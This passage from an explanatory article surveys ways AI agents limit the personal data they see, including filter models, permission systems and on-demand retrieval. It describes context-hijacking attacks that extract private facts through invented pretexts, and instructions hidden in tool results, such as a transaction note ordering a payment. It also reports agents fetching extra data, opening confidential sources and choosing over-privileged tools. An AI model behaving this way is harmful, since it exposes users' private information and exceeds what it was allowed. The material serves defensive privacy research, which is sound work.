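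The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked people to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28 percent of their rewrites worked, compared with 50 percent of ChatGPT's. In one text, the writer said people respected them more for driving them around, and a model could infer from this that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed "driving them around" to giving people rides, which left the clue intact. Such rewording was the most common strategy and the least successful, while making the text more ambiguous worked 71 percent of the time.

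The synthetic texts described fictional people, so users may be more alert with their own information. The problem still applies to the doctor's appointment. A user who removes their mental health history but leaves in their list of medications may still reveal that history.

### Help with redaction

Software can draw the user's attention to details they would otherwise miss. Rescriber is a browser extension that highlights personal information in a message before the user sends it to ChatGPT. The user can keep each detail, replace it with a placeholder or make it more general, for example by changing a street address to "near Central Park". The extension then replaces any placeholders in the reply with the original details.

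Zhou and colleagues tested it with 12 people, who each edited one of their own prompts and one that the researchers supplied. In 49 of 58 attempts (84 percent), the person was satisfied with the answer. In those attempts, people removed or generalized an average of 3.7 details from an email task, 30 from a data table and 2.8 from the therapist letter, but only 1.3 from their own prompts. GPT-4o rated most of the answers about as good as those from the unedited prompts, except for the data table, where the many placeholders made the analysis somewhat worse.

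One participant removed some health information, expected a less thorough answer, and was surprised to get a very similar one. If that is typical, people overshare partly because they overestimate how much a model needs, and they could learn this by trying to share less. The study did not establish the smallest selection of information that would still give a good answer, so it cannot show how much more people could have removed.

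The participants were also poor judges of the tool. One version of Rescriber used GPT-4o and the other a small model that can run on a laptop. In a separate benchmark, the GPT-4o version found 88 percent of personal details and the smaller one 63 percent. People removed about twice as many details with GPT-4o, yet their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Zhou and colleagues warn of a false sense of privacy, because a user who relies on the highlighting can't see what it missed. All 12 participants already had privacy concerns and worked while a researcher watched, so ordinary users might redact less.

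Rescriber looks for explicit personal details, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment it rarely prevented inference. It detected something in 78 percent of the texts. In those texts, replacing details with placeholders blocked the inference 24 percent of the time, and generalizing them blocked it 12 percent of the time.

### The burden of repeated choices

A phone app asks for permission when the user installs it or when it first needs something such as the user's location. Wu and colleagues argue that neither approach suits an agent. Nobody knows at installation what later tasks will need, and a single task can require many pieces of data, so asking about each one would undo the convenience of having an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues see a basic conflict between consent and agency. Even in the Rescriber study, where people only had to review their own message, one participant regretted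 losing the habit of typing and pressing enter.

Repeated choices also produce more mistakes. If a user makes the right decision about each item 95 percent of the time, the chance of getting 20 independent items all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. That optimistically assumes the user pays as much attention to the last question as to the first.

Kochar and colleagues reply that the answer is better controls. In their design, the agent uses only the data that the task requires unless the user allows more. When one agent calls another, it passes on the user's preferences with the data. They built eight prototypes to show that this is feasible. In one, an update adds an email tool and a behavior tracker to an assistant six months after the user signed up. The assistant could normally use both immediately, but the prototype keeps them off until the user approves. In another, an agent books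 a weekend trip. Under the platform's defaults, four of its six actions run without the user's approval, while the user's own settings make it ask before doing anything the user has not explicitly allowed.

In several prototypes, the user received the same answer with and without the privacy settings. But these are the designers' own demonstrations, and no outside users have tried them. Kochar and colleagues acknowledge that adding controls could cause the same fatigue as cookie banners, and they leave user studies to future work. They also say that working out what data a request requires is an unsolved problem, and it must be solved before sharing only the necessary data can be the default.

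Broader rules could reduce the number of questions. In Wu and colleagues' study, about 85 percent of people either allowed everything or refused everything when the task concerned entertainment or the smart home, so one question might be enough for each of those areas. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32 to 44 percent were that consistent. A single rule for all financial tasks, where mistakes cost the most, would often be wrong.

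Another way to spare the user is to ask only about exceptions, as AirGapAgent does when the agent requests more information than its filter passed on. Some products let software make the decision instead, such as Claude Code, which now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions for the user.

Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts what a particular user would decide, based on that person's earlier choices and those of people with similar preferences. It was 85.1 percent accurate overall and 94.4 percent accurate on its most confident predictions. Without any history of the user's choices, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and adding choices from one to four earlier requests raised it by 10.8 points. These scores measure agreement with the user, and because people overshare, a model that copied them perfectly would also share more than the task needs.

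## The case for a separate model as filter

A separate model, the minimizer, can judge what the task needs instead of copying the user's choices. It reads the user's request and all of the user's data, but it has no contact with the clinic, restaurant or website that the agent will deal with, so nobody there can persuade it to release anything. The agent has that contact, but it holds only the user data that the minimizer passed on.

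Bagdasarian and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the list of 26 facts, explain why one capable agent with good judgment may not be enough, even though it might seem simpler. A model can learn never to give out instructions for making a bomb, because no situation calls for them, but whether it should share a personal fact depends on who is asking. An attacker who wants the user's list of medications only has to convince the agent that it is talking to the doctor's office. Even if the agent applies the right rule, it will give the list away because it has a false account of the situation. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this attack context hijacking.

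### Two models with a gap between them

AirGapAgent is named after the practice of keeping a secure network physically disconnected from others, so that data crosses only when a person carries it. The design splits the assistant's work between two language models, a minimizer and a conversational agent.

The user describes a task, t, in ordinary words. The user's data, U, is a set of labeled facts, such as "allergies: peanuts". Before the assistant contacts anyone, the minimizer, M, selects the facts that suit the task:

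U_min = M(t, U)

The minimizer goes through the labels one at a time, determines whether the user should reveal that kind of fact for this task, and copies out the facts that pass. It also follows a general instruction about how freely the user wants to share. The default is to share whatever the goal requires.

The conversational agent, A, talks to the outside party. When that party asks a question, q, the reply depends on the question, the task and the selected facts:

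reply = A(q, t, U_min)

An ordinary assistant would use A(q, t, U), so all the data U would be available when it handles the outside party's query q. In AirGapAgent, the minimizer selects the data U_min before q arrives, so q cannot influence the selection. The outside party may still deceive the conversational agent completely, but it can get no more than U_min.

Sometimes an honest outside party needs more than the minimizer selected. A doctor's office might ask about the patient's lifestyle, which the user's request didn't mention. The agent can then put the question to the user. If the user approves, the system adds permission for that one fact and the agent shares it.

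### What the filter protected and what it cost

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented profiles of 26 facts each, in eight situations that included a doctor's appointment, a restaurant booking, a job interview and a request for film ideas. An outside party asked for each fact in a separate conversation of one question and one answer, for a total of 4,160 questions. The party was either honest and simply asked, or manipulative and added an invented reason that would make sharing seem right.

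The researchers also picked out an easier subset of 20 facts and six situations, where it is fairly obvious what to share. The headline figures come from this subset. With Gemini Ultra, manipulation reduced the share of private facts the unfiltered agent protected from 94 percent to 45 percent, while the filtered agent stayed at 97 percent. The table gives results for Gemini Ultra on both sets, in percent. "Protected" is the share of inappropriate requests where the agent did not reveal the fact, and "shared" is the share of appropriate requests where it gave the right answer.

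| Questions | Agent | Protected, honest party | Protected, manipulation | Shared, honest party | Shared, manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier subset | No filter | 94.4 | 45.2 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| Easier subset | AirGapAgent | 97.2 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Full set | No filter | 88.5 | 33.1 | 91.6 | 98.0 |
| Full set | AirGapAgent | 96.8 | 93.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 |

On the full set, manipulation extracted two thirds of the private facts from the unfiltered agent and 7 percent from the filtered one. Three other models showed the same pattern on the easier subset, although with GPT-4 the filtered agent's protection fell to 87 percent. All four models date from early 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate, which would shrink the filter's advantage.

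The filter made the agent less useful. With an honest party on the full set, the unfiltered agent failed to supply 8.4 percent of the facts it should have shared, compared with 16.1 percent for the filtered agent. The scoring gave no credit for asking the user, so in practice asking would turn some of those failures into interruptions.

The minimizer also let through about one in ten of the facts it should have withheld. It did worst with the number of hours the user exercises, which it withheld only 40 percent of the time. When an honest party asked for a fact that had got through, the conversational agent usually declined to share it, which brought protection to 97 percent. The agent disclosed more of these facts when the other party manipulated it.

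An agent can also guess information it never received. In the main test, the agent chose from four possible answers. When it had to answer in its own words, protection under manipulation fell to 84 percent, partly because an email address can reveal a name or gender. The scoring counts anything except a refusal as a failure, so it overstates the leak. For example, the minimizer always withheld information about the user's pets when it should have, but the agent refused to answer questions about them only 30 percent of the time, presumably because it made up the other answers.

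Gemini Ultra wrote the profiles and also labeled which facts were appropriate to share in each situation. The researchers checked its labels, and other models' labels mostly matched, but some of Gemini Ultra's are odd. It labeled the home address inappropriate to share in all eight situations, including the doctor's appointment. It labeled vacation preferences appropriate for a job interview, because an employer might need them to schedule shifts. A filter could do well on this test and still withhold a patient's address from a real clinic.

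Protection also depends on how clearly the user states the task. When the researchers gave only the general area, such as health care, instead of the full description, protection against an honest party fell from 96.8 to 68.6 percent. For film ideas it fell from 96 to 50 percent. Vague requests, which are common, give the minimizer little information about what the task requires.

### A disposable agent for each task

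AirGapAgent protects a single exchange but doesn't address what happens if a hostile message stays in the assistant's memory and affects the next task. To deal with this, AgentSandbox, a design by Zhang and colleagues that separates a long-lived agent from short-lived ones, adds several layers around a minimizer.

The long-lived agent never communicates with outside services. When the user makes a request, the minimizer selects data from the user's profile, and the system creates a short-lived agent to do that one task with the selected data. A firewall with fixed rules checks everything that passes between the short-lived agent and the outside. It converts incoming text to a set format, which makes it harder for stray instructions to get through. A response filter then checks the results before the long-lived agent sees them. When the task ends, the system deletes the short-lived agent,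 along with anything an attacker has planted in its context.

Nobody has to write detailed rules for the minimizer. An automatic process tries different prompts for the minimizer, the short-lived agent and the response filter, scores each version on how well it balances finishing the task with protecting data, and keeps the best.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which attackers hide instructions in tool results. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed without an attack and the percentage of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal.

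| Tasks | Completed, no defense | Completed, AgentSandbox | Attacks succeeded, no defense | Attacks succeeded, AgentSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 87.5 | 87.5 | 49.3 | 5.6 |
| Slack messaging | 95.2 | 90.5 | 74.3 | 3.8 |
| Travel | 75.0 | 80.0 | 27.1 | 7.1 |
| Office work | 77.5 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 83.8 | 82.0 | 44.4 | 4.3 |

The paper's text gives 58.84 percent as the average attack success rate without a defense, but that figure matches the average share of tasks completed under attack. AgentSandbox raised that share to 65 percent because attacks diverted the agent less often. The share fell only in banking, from 78 to 67 percent.

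These are good results, but it is hard to tell how much withholding information contributed to them. The minimizer's prompt also tells it to choose which tools to allow, limit what each one can do, block suspicious websites and look for signs of an attack. Selecting data from the user's profile is the last item on the list. Zhang and colleagues did not test the parts separately, and a simpler defense that only removes unneeded tools reduced attack success to 8.9 percent.

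One of their examples suggests that permissions provided much of the protection. A user asks how much they spent in March 2022, and a note attached to a bank transaction contains an instruction to send money to a stranger first. The agent in AgentSandbox tries to follow the instruction. The payment fails because the policy for that task does not allow the payment tool. Removing facts from the user's profile would not have helped, since the agent had to read the transactions to answer the question.

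### Filtering what is on the screen

An agent that operates a computer takes in whatever is on the screen as well as any stored profile. If the user asks for help replying to an email, the model may also receive notifications, text from other windows and a login code that has just arrived. When the model runs on a company's server, all of this leaves the user's device.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, put a small model on the device to filter each screen before anything leaves it. They work with the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, headings and text on a screen that exists mainly for assistive software such as screen readers. Minim gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. Sensitivity, s, is the same whatever the task, while necessity, n, depends on what the user has asked for. A fixed rule then applies:

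- If n is below 1, remove the element.
- If n is at least 1 and s is at least 5, replace the sensitive text with a placeholder.
- If n is at least 1 and s is below 5, keep the element unchanged.

Because the rule is separate from the scores, a user or administrator can make the filter stricter without retraining the model.

During training, a mistake about necessity counts for more when the element is sensitive and the task does not need it. The weight on each mistake is

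1 + (s/10) × (1 − n/10)

A login code that is irrelevant to the task has an s of 10 and an n of 0, so its weight is 2, while a decorative heading with no sensitivity has a weight of 1. The model therefore learns to be most careful with sensitive information the task doesn't require.

Yu and colleagues built their data from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages and added invented login codes, password prompts and private messages. On 662 test cases, Minim kept about 12 percent of the elements, close to the share of relevant elements in the training data, which was about 14 percent. It kept 94.9 percent of the elements that the task needed, and 99.3 percent of the necessary buttons and other controls. Leakage, the amount of unnecessary text weighted by its sensitivity, fell to 10.1 percent of what the full screen would have exposed.

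Seven general language models, following written scoring instructions, did worse at the same job. They retained slightly more of the necessary elements than Minim (95.1 to 96.6 percent) but leaked two to three times as much. The largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, leaked the most, so a larger model is not necessarily a better filter, at least when it hasn't been trained to filter.

Minim's result is limited evidence that an agent could finish its tasks, because Yu and colleagues counted the elements that survived filtering and did not run an agent on the filtered screens. They counted an element as retained even if a placeholder had replaced its value. If the task is to enter a login code, the rule hides the code, and the agent cannot log in unless software on the device fills in the real value. Tasks that involved finding or reading information lost about 8 percent of their necessary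 elements, which was more than the average.

Yu and colleagues designed Minim for a remote service that does its job honestly but collects whatever it sees. They assume the user's device is secure and do not consider attackers who plant instructions on a page. They judge each screen separately, so they do not measure how much combining many filtered screens could reveal.

### Letting the agent say what it is looking for

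Filters can also save money, even when no private information needs protecting. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Pruner* that a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 76 percent of its tokens to read files and directories. Much of what it read had little to do with the problem but stayed in the context for the remaining steps.

With SWE-Pruner, the agent can attach a question, such as "How is authentication handled?", to any command that reads a file. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters scores each token in the file for relevance to that question, then averages the scores for each line. It passes on only the lines that average above 0.5. A line whose four tokens score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 averages 0.6, so it stays. Keeping or removing whole lines leaves the code readable, which is often not the case with methods that delete individual words.

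The small model learned from about 61,000 examples. In each, a larger model had answered a question about a piece of code and cited the lines it used.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, with two different models running the agent.

| Model | Filter | Problems solved | Steps per problem | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
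| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 353 (70.6%) | 51.0 | 911,000 | $0.504 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Pruner | 360 (72.0%) | 41.7 | 701,000 | $0.369 |
| GLM-4.6 | None | 277 (55.4%) | 49.3 | 791,000 | $0.055 |
| GLM-4.6 | SWE-Pruner | 283 (56.6%) | 36.6 | 488,000 | $0.035 |

Chance could easily explain six or seven extra solutions out of 500, so the filter probably didn't make the agents much better at programming. Its main benefit was to cut token use by 23 to 38 percent without lowering their success rate. Other ways of shortening the text lowered success in a smaller comparison, so the choice of what to cut mattered.

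Some of the savings may come from the agent's instructions rather than the filter. The agent with SWE-Pruner was told to read widely and then edit the code in one attempt, without tests or retries. In one of the paper's examples, the unfiltered agent wrote scripts to check its work. If that agent was not given the same instructions, it would have taken more steps even with the filter.

The results were mixed when agents answered questions about three code repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher with the filter on all three. GLM-4.6 scored the same on one and slightly lower on the other two, and took 29 to 41 percent more steps because it opened more files before answering. It still used fewer tokens overall.

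A bad selection is easier to recover from with SWE-Pruner than with AirGapAgent. The agent can leave out the question and get the whole file, and its instructions suggest doing so when the filtered version lacks something. Recovery takes only one extra step, as long as the agent notices the problem. But being able to bypass the filter makes SWE-Pruner useless for privacy, since an attacker who controls the agent can have it read the file again unfiltered.

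### Where the trust goes

A filter has to read all of the data to withhold part of it. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey of such designs, lists AirGapAgent's minimizer as a trusted component that reads the full profile. Filtering moves trust from the agent to the filter. If the filter runs on a company's server, that company has all 26 facts, however few reach the agent.

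A separate filter can still be an improvement because it has a single job and needs no web browser, payment tool or contact with strangers, so there are fewer ways to attack it. It may also be small enough to run on the user's own device, as Minim does, while the model that carries out the task runs elsewhere.

However, a filter is isolated from outsiders only if they can't add to the data it reads. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume that both the user's request and the user's data are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a list of 26 facts, but they say the data could in principle include emails and documents. Strangers write much of what is in a mailbox, so an attacker who can't reach the minimizer through the clinic's booking page could send the user an email and wait for the minimizer to read it. AgentSandbox may also be vulnerable because it adjusts the minimizer's prompt according to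 task outcomes, which outsiders can influence.

The filter must also be the agent's only route to the data. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that web agents given a minimal summary of the user's data often fetched more from other sources they could reach, or made up the missing value.

Software can protect data without trusting any model's judgment. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that lets an agent use private facts but controls where they go. The agent writes its plan as a short program that refers to facts by name, such as "date of birth". Ordinary software tracks each fact as the program runs. Before a fact is shared with anyone, the software checks whether the user has allowed that recipient to have it. If the user hasn't decided yet, the software asks and saves the answer for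 next time.

GAAP also keeps a log of what each outside service has received. Suppose the agent checks the user in for a flight and later forwards the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number the airline received at check-in, so GAAP assumes it does and checks whether the friend is allowed to have that number.

In tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to extract data and lowered task success by up to 10 percent. This is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called confinement. However, GAAP needs tools with clearly defined inputs and outputs, so it doesn't suit coding agents that write their own scripts. It also relies on accurate descriptions of what each tool does with data, which Stanley and colleagues expect a public library to provide, and on the user's answers, though people tend to approve more than a task requires. A minimizer would still be useful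 alongside GAAP, because the user wouldn't have to answer questions about facts the agent never received.

A minimizer needs to understand the task about as well as the agent does. Predicting that a physiotherapist will want the patient's exercise hours and a dentist probably won't requires knowledge of what happens at both appointments. Bagdasarian and colleagues used the same model for both roles, so their minimizer was as capable as their agent. A smaller filter costs less to run, but it needs a narrower job. Yu and colleagues tested Minim on only 27 types of task, and SWE-Pruner depends on the agent to describe what it needs.

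### Needs that appear after the selection

AirGapAgent's minimizer is safe from manipulation by the outside party because it finishes before that party says anything. For the same reason, it cannot adjust to needs that emerge during the task. Suppose the clinic has no free slots next week but offers a video call, which requires an email address. The minimizer may have left out the address because nothing in the request suggested that the clinic would need it.

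Running the minimizer again with the new information would solve this, but that information comes from the clinic's page, and whoever wrote the page could then influence the minimizer. SWE-Pruner accepts this risk. Its agent asks a new question at each step, after reading files that other people may have written, so someone who misleads the agent can also influence what the filter selects. This matters little when the filter only saves tokens, but it would matter a great deal if the filter were protecting a medical history. Kochar and colleagues list this as an open problem in data minimization: how to give an agent minimal access, without burdening the user, when nobody knows at the start what the agent will need.

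Escalation lets AirGapAgent add a fact without exposing the minimizer. It works best when the outside party asks for the missing fact directly, for example through a booking form, because the agent will almost certainly notice the request. It helps the user with the broken ankle who wants ideas for a relaxing weekend much less, because nobody asks about injuries.

Escalation also brings the attacker's request to the user. Bagdasarian and colleagues compare context hijacking to phishing, which fools many people, and an invented reason that would have persuaded the agent may persuade the user too. But the user knows whether they have dealt with this clinic before, and they can call it to check.

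Their judgment is likely to be weakest when an outsider spreads requests over several rounds. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested only single questions, and *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* notes that AirGapAgent has no formal limit on what an outsider could learn over many rounds. A dishonest clinic could ask for a date of birth on Monday, an address on Tuesday and a list of medications on Wednesday, with a plausible reason each time.

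## The case for letting the agent look for itself

With just-in-time retrieval, an agent fetches information as it works, whereas a minimizer has to predict what the task will need before the clinic has answered. When the agent learns that the clinic only has video calls next week, it looks up the user's email address. Supporters think an agent partway through a task can judge relevance better than a user or a filter can at the start.

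In its guide to context engineering, Anthropic describes an agent that starts with pointers to data, such as file paths, saved database queries or web links, instead of the data itself. The agent then uses its tools to load what each step requires. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyzes large databases this way. It writes a query, saves the results and looks at the first or last few lines, so most of the data never enters the agent's context.

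The agent can also learn from the pointers themselves. A file named test_utils.py in a folder of tests presumably does a different job from a file of the same name in the program's core logic. A file's size suggests how complex it is, and its date suggests whether it is still current. Each thing the agent finds helps it decide where to look next.

Anthropic concedes that searching during the task is slower than having the data ready. An agent with poor tools or guidance may also fill its context with dead ends or miss something important. For some settings, Anthropic therefore suggests loading some information at the start and letting the agent find the rest. Claude Code, for example, loads the developer's CLAUDE.md file in full and then searches the project itself. Anthropic expects people to select less of the information as models improve.

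### From the first search to the edit

The table shows an invented run in which a developer asks a coding agent to fix a clinic's booking site that displays appointments an hour early in summer.

| Step | What the agent does | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the task | Instructions, tool descriptions, the project's context file and the bug report, but no code |
| 2 | Searches every file for "timezone" | 12 matching lines, each with its file path |
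| 3 | Opens part of booking/slots.py | 55 lines, which use a function named to_local |
| 4 | Opens notifications/reminders.py | 60 lines that have nothing to do with the bug |
| 5 | Searches for the definition of to_local | One line, in utils/clock.py |
| 6 | Opens that function | 30 lines, which apply winter time all year |
| 7 | Opens the existing tests for the clock | 40 lines |
| 8 | Corrects the function and adds a test | The text of both changes |
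| 9 | Runs the tests | The results |

The bug report doesn't mention clock.py, and a filter that selects text about appointments would probably have left it out. The agent found the file because of a name it saw in step 3. It read only 185 lines of code before making the edit. But 60 of those lines were useless, and in a typical harness they stay in the context for the rest of the task.

### Skills and tool search

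A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of job, often with scripts to run. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills load in three stages. At the start, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. If one looks useful, the agent opens the full instructions. It may then run a script, and the data the script retrieves enters the context only at that point.

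Tool search applies the same idea to tool descriptions. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an agent connected to GitHub, Slack and three monitoring services. The descriptions of their 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. With tool search, the developer marks most tools as deferred, and the harness replaces their descriptions with a search tool of about 500 tokens. When the agent needs GitHub, it searches for "github" and receives the few matching descriptions. They enter the context after the search, so the opening text stays the same and caching still works.

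What the agent finds depends on how well someone has described it. Anthropic's tool search uses names and descriptions, so it is likely to find a tool named search_customer_orders whose description lists what it returns, but it may miss one named query_db_orders whose description is "Execute order query".

### Tests of loading on demand

In Anthropic's example of a setup with more than 50 tools, tool search reduced the opening context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In internal tests with large tool libraries, it raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49 to 74 percent and Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. That is 49 percent fewer errors for Opus 4 and 42 percent fewer for Opus 4.5, so tool search still helped the newer model substantially. Anthropic does not describe the test tasks or say how many there were.

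The benefit of letting an agent search for its tools depends on how many there are. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, Claude gets significantly worse at choosing the right tool once it has 30 to 50 to choose from. With fewer than ten tools, or with tools that every session uses, searching may not be worth the delay.

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, got a less encouraging result for skills. Its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compared ways of giving coding agents documentation for Next.js 16 features, which many models had not learned in training. The two 53 percent figures in the table come from The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, a news report on the same tests.

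| Documentation available to the agent | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A skill the agent could open | 53% |
| The skill, with explicit instructions to use it | 79% |
| An 8-kilobyte index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

Without explicit instructions, the agent never opened the skill in 56 percent of cases, even though the documentation was available. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* treats this as a general problem, because an agent can't work unsupervised unless the model decides when to load context, but nobody can be certain that it will.

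Vercel's winning file was a compressed index, so its result doesn't show that an agent should be given everything. Next.js (2026) now adds an AGENTS.md file to new projects by default. The standard text in Next.js's documentation warns the agent that its training may be out of date and tells it to read the relevant guide in a specific folder before writing code. The agent is told at the start why and where to look, but it still fetches the guide itself.

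The gain has held up with newer models. In a March 2026 run of 21 tasks, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports that AGENTS.md raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 71 to 100 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76 to 100 and GPT-5.4 from 86 to 95. These gains are much larger than the 2.4 points that Gloaguen and colleagues measured for developers' own context files, probably because Vercel designed its tests around facts the models lacked, while an ordinary context file mostly repeats what an agent could find in the project.

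### Reading something to decide whether to read it

An agent that selects its own context usually has to read a document to judge whether it matters. By then the document is already in the agent's context, where it can distract the agent and any private facts in it can leak. If the agent doesn't read the document, it has to rely on a label, such as a file name, a subject line or a tool description.

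The 60 useless lines from reminders.py are harmless. But suppose the assistant booking the doctor's appointment opens a letter to see whether it concerns the appointment, and the letter contains a psychiatric diagnosis. The diagnosis stays in the assistant's context even if it decides the letter is irrelevant. A minimizer would have to read the letter too, but unlike the assistant, it never communicates with the clinic.

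Labels solve much of this when they are accurate and the content is predictable. An assistant doesn't need to see a driver's license number to know that booking a doctor's appointment won't require it. A list of labels also shows the agent what information exists. If the user with the broken ankle had an entry for recent injuries, the assistant might check it before recommending a hike, even though the user asked only about the weekend.

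Some labels, though, reveal what they are supposed to protect, such as a folder named after an addiction clinic. Labels also influence what the agent reads, which gives an attacker a reason to write a tempting one.

A summary also can't replace the content it describes. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer 45 questions about how 15 pieces of Python code behave. The model answered 27 correctly when given the code, but only 4 when given a short summary in ordinary language. The summaries were no more useful when Sonnet 4.6 wrote them than when a model with 3 billion parameters did. A summary might still help an agent choose which file to open, though in an exploratory test, searching through a hierarchy of summaries did not beat ordinary search.

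Once an agent has found the code it needs to change, it may not need much of the surrounding code. Sam-Bodden tested the same model on 70 problems. It solved 19 when given the whole of each file that the correct solution changed, and 25 when given little more than the code that needed editing, which took about a quarter of the tokens. The difference in problems solved could be chance (p = 0.07), and the trimmed version also gave the model a hint about where to make the change.

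One way around the circularity is to have something else do the reading. SWE-Pruner uses a small model to read each file for the agent, and ordinary code can do the job too. In an example from Anthropic, a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. Claude writes a script to add up more than 2,000 expense items, rather than reading them all itself, so only two or three names enter the context. On complex research tasks, this technique cut average token use by 37 percent. It works when the agent can specify the calculation, but a simple script can't identify an unexpected letter as important.

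The lead agent can also have a subagent do the reading. Anthropic reports that a subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This spares the lead agent the distraction, although the subagent has still seen everything. Clearing old tool results from the context also limits later distraction, but it can't take back anything the agent has already sent.

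### What coding agents open and what they use

Agents that search freely often read irrelevant code and lose track of the code they need. *ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,136 programming problems from 66 repositories. For each problem, experienced developers marked the code needed to solve it, keeping the selection as small as they could. To check a selection, the researchers gave GPT-5 only that code and tested whether any of five attempts solved the problem.

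They then recorded every piece of code that four models opened on a subset of 500 problems. Before submitting a solution, each agent had to list the code it had relied on. In the table, "usage drop" measures how much of the code an agent found while searching was missing from its final context.

| Model | Necessary lines retrieved | Retrieved lines that were necessary | Usage drop | Problems solved |
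|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 0.43 | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 0.44 | 40.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that all four models favor reading broadly over reading precisely. At the level of single lines, this is true only of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two also solved the most problems. That makes sense when missing a line can ruin the solution and reading an extra one does little harm. With only four models, though, the experiment can't separate the effect of broad reading from that of general ability.

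Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 found relevant code but left much of it out of their final lists of the code they used, which suggests that finding the right code is only part of the difficulty. The agents wrote those lists themselves, so they may have used code they didn't mention.

The models also searched in very different ways. GPT-5 took about 6 steps per problem and read 119 lines at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 14 steps and read 30 lines at a time, and Devstral 2 took 22 steps and read 12.

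More elaborate search tools made little difference. With GPT-5, an agent with only simple shell commands solved 47 percent of the problems. Four other agents, with tools such as search by meaning or a map of how the code fits together, solved between 45 and 51 percent.

Agents have similar trouble choosing from records of past work. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) includes 376 programming tasks related to earlier ones. When agents searched the earlier records themselves, they often gained little and sometimes did worse. They did best when given a short summary of the correct record, which was selected with knowledge of the right answer (an "oracle" selection).

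A small pilot supports giving agents search results before they start. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, Qin and Xie (2026) gave agents either files from an automatic search or random irrelevant files at the start of 45 tasks. With the search results, the agents identified the relevant files more accurately and explored less afterward. They did better still when given the correct files, so the automatic search could be much improved.

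### Choosing between private and public sources

When a coding agent reads too much, it mostly wastes tokens. An agent with access to someone's accounts can also read things it doesn't need to see. Biéchy and colleagues tested this with 55 invented tasks, each missing one fact the agent needed. To book a ride from the airport, for example, the agent needs the arrival terminal. It can get the same answer by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page or opening the user's travel account, which also contains passport details.

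The agent saw a neutral description of each source before choosing. The researchers tested five open models and varied the order of the sources. They counted only runs in which the agent obtained the fact and then completed an accepted action, for a total of 3,300 runs per model in each condition.

On average, the agents opened the confidential source in 30 percent of runs, with rates of 10 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 45 percent for Gemma 4. When the user was unavailable, the average rose to 45 percent and gpt-oss-120b reached 42 percent. It had held back largely because it could ask the user instead. Telling the agent that the task was urgent made no difference.

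The type of information mattered even more than the model. Nemotron Cascade 2 used the confidential source in 2 percent of runs involving private communications and 73 percent of those involving biometric or genetic data. Each category had only five tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The researchers then tried two kinds of guidance. One was an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source that was sufficient. The other was a label on each source, which rated asking the user as "minimal", the public source as "low" and the confidential source as "extreme".

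| Guidance | Runs that used the confidential source |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Instruction | 28.9% |
| Labels | 22.7% |
| Instruction and correct labels | 14.9% |
| Instruction, with "minimal" and "extreme" swapped | 33.8% |

The instruction and labels worked much better together than separately, perhaps because the instruction specifies what to prefer and the labels identify which source that is. Swapping the labels eliminated the benefit, so the labels did more than remind the agent about privacy.

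The swapped labels affected some models more than others. They raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the confidential source to 17.7 percent of runs, from 8.3 percent with the instruction alone. They had almost no effect on Gemma 4, which may have detected that the labels contradicted the descriptions. Someone has to verify the labels before a model that relies on them uses them.

All five are open models that the researchers could run on their own hardware, and stronger models may choose differently. The study also did not measure how much the agents' questions would annoy a real user.

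### Choosing between tools

Agents also tend to pick tools that are more powerful than necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the earlier finding that 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30 percent of 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools that can all do the job, three with ordinary privileges and three with more. In one scenario, an agent asked to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or bypass its checks by writing directly to the database.

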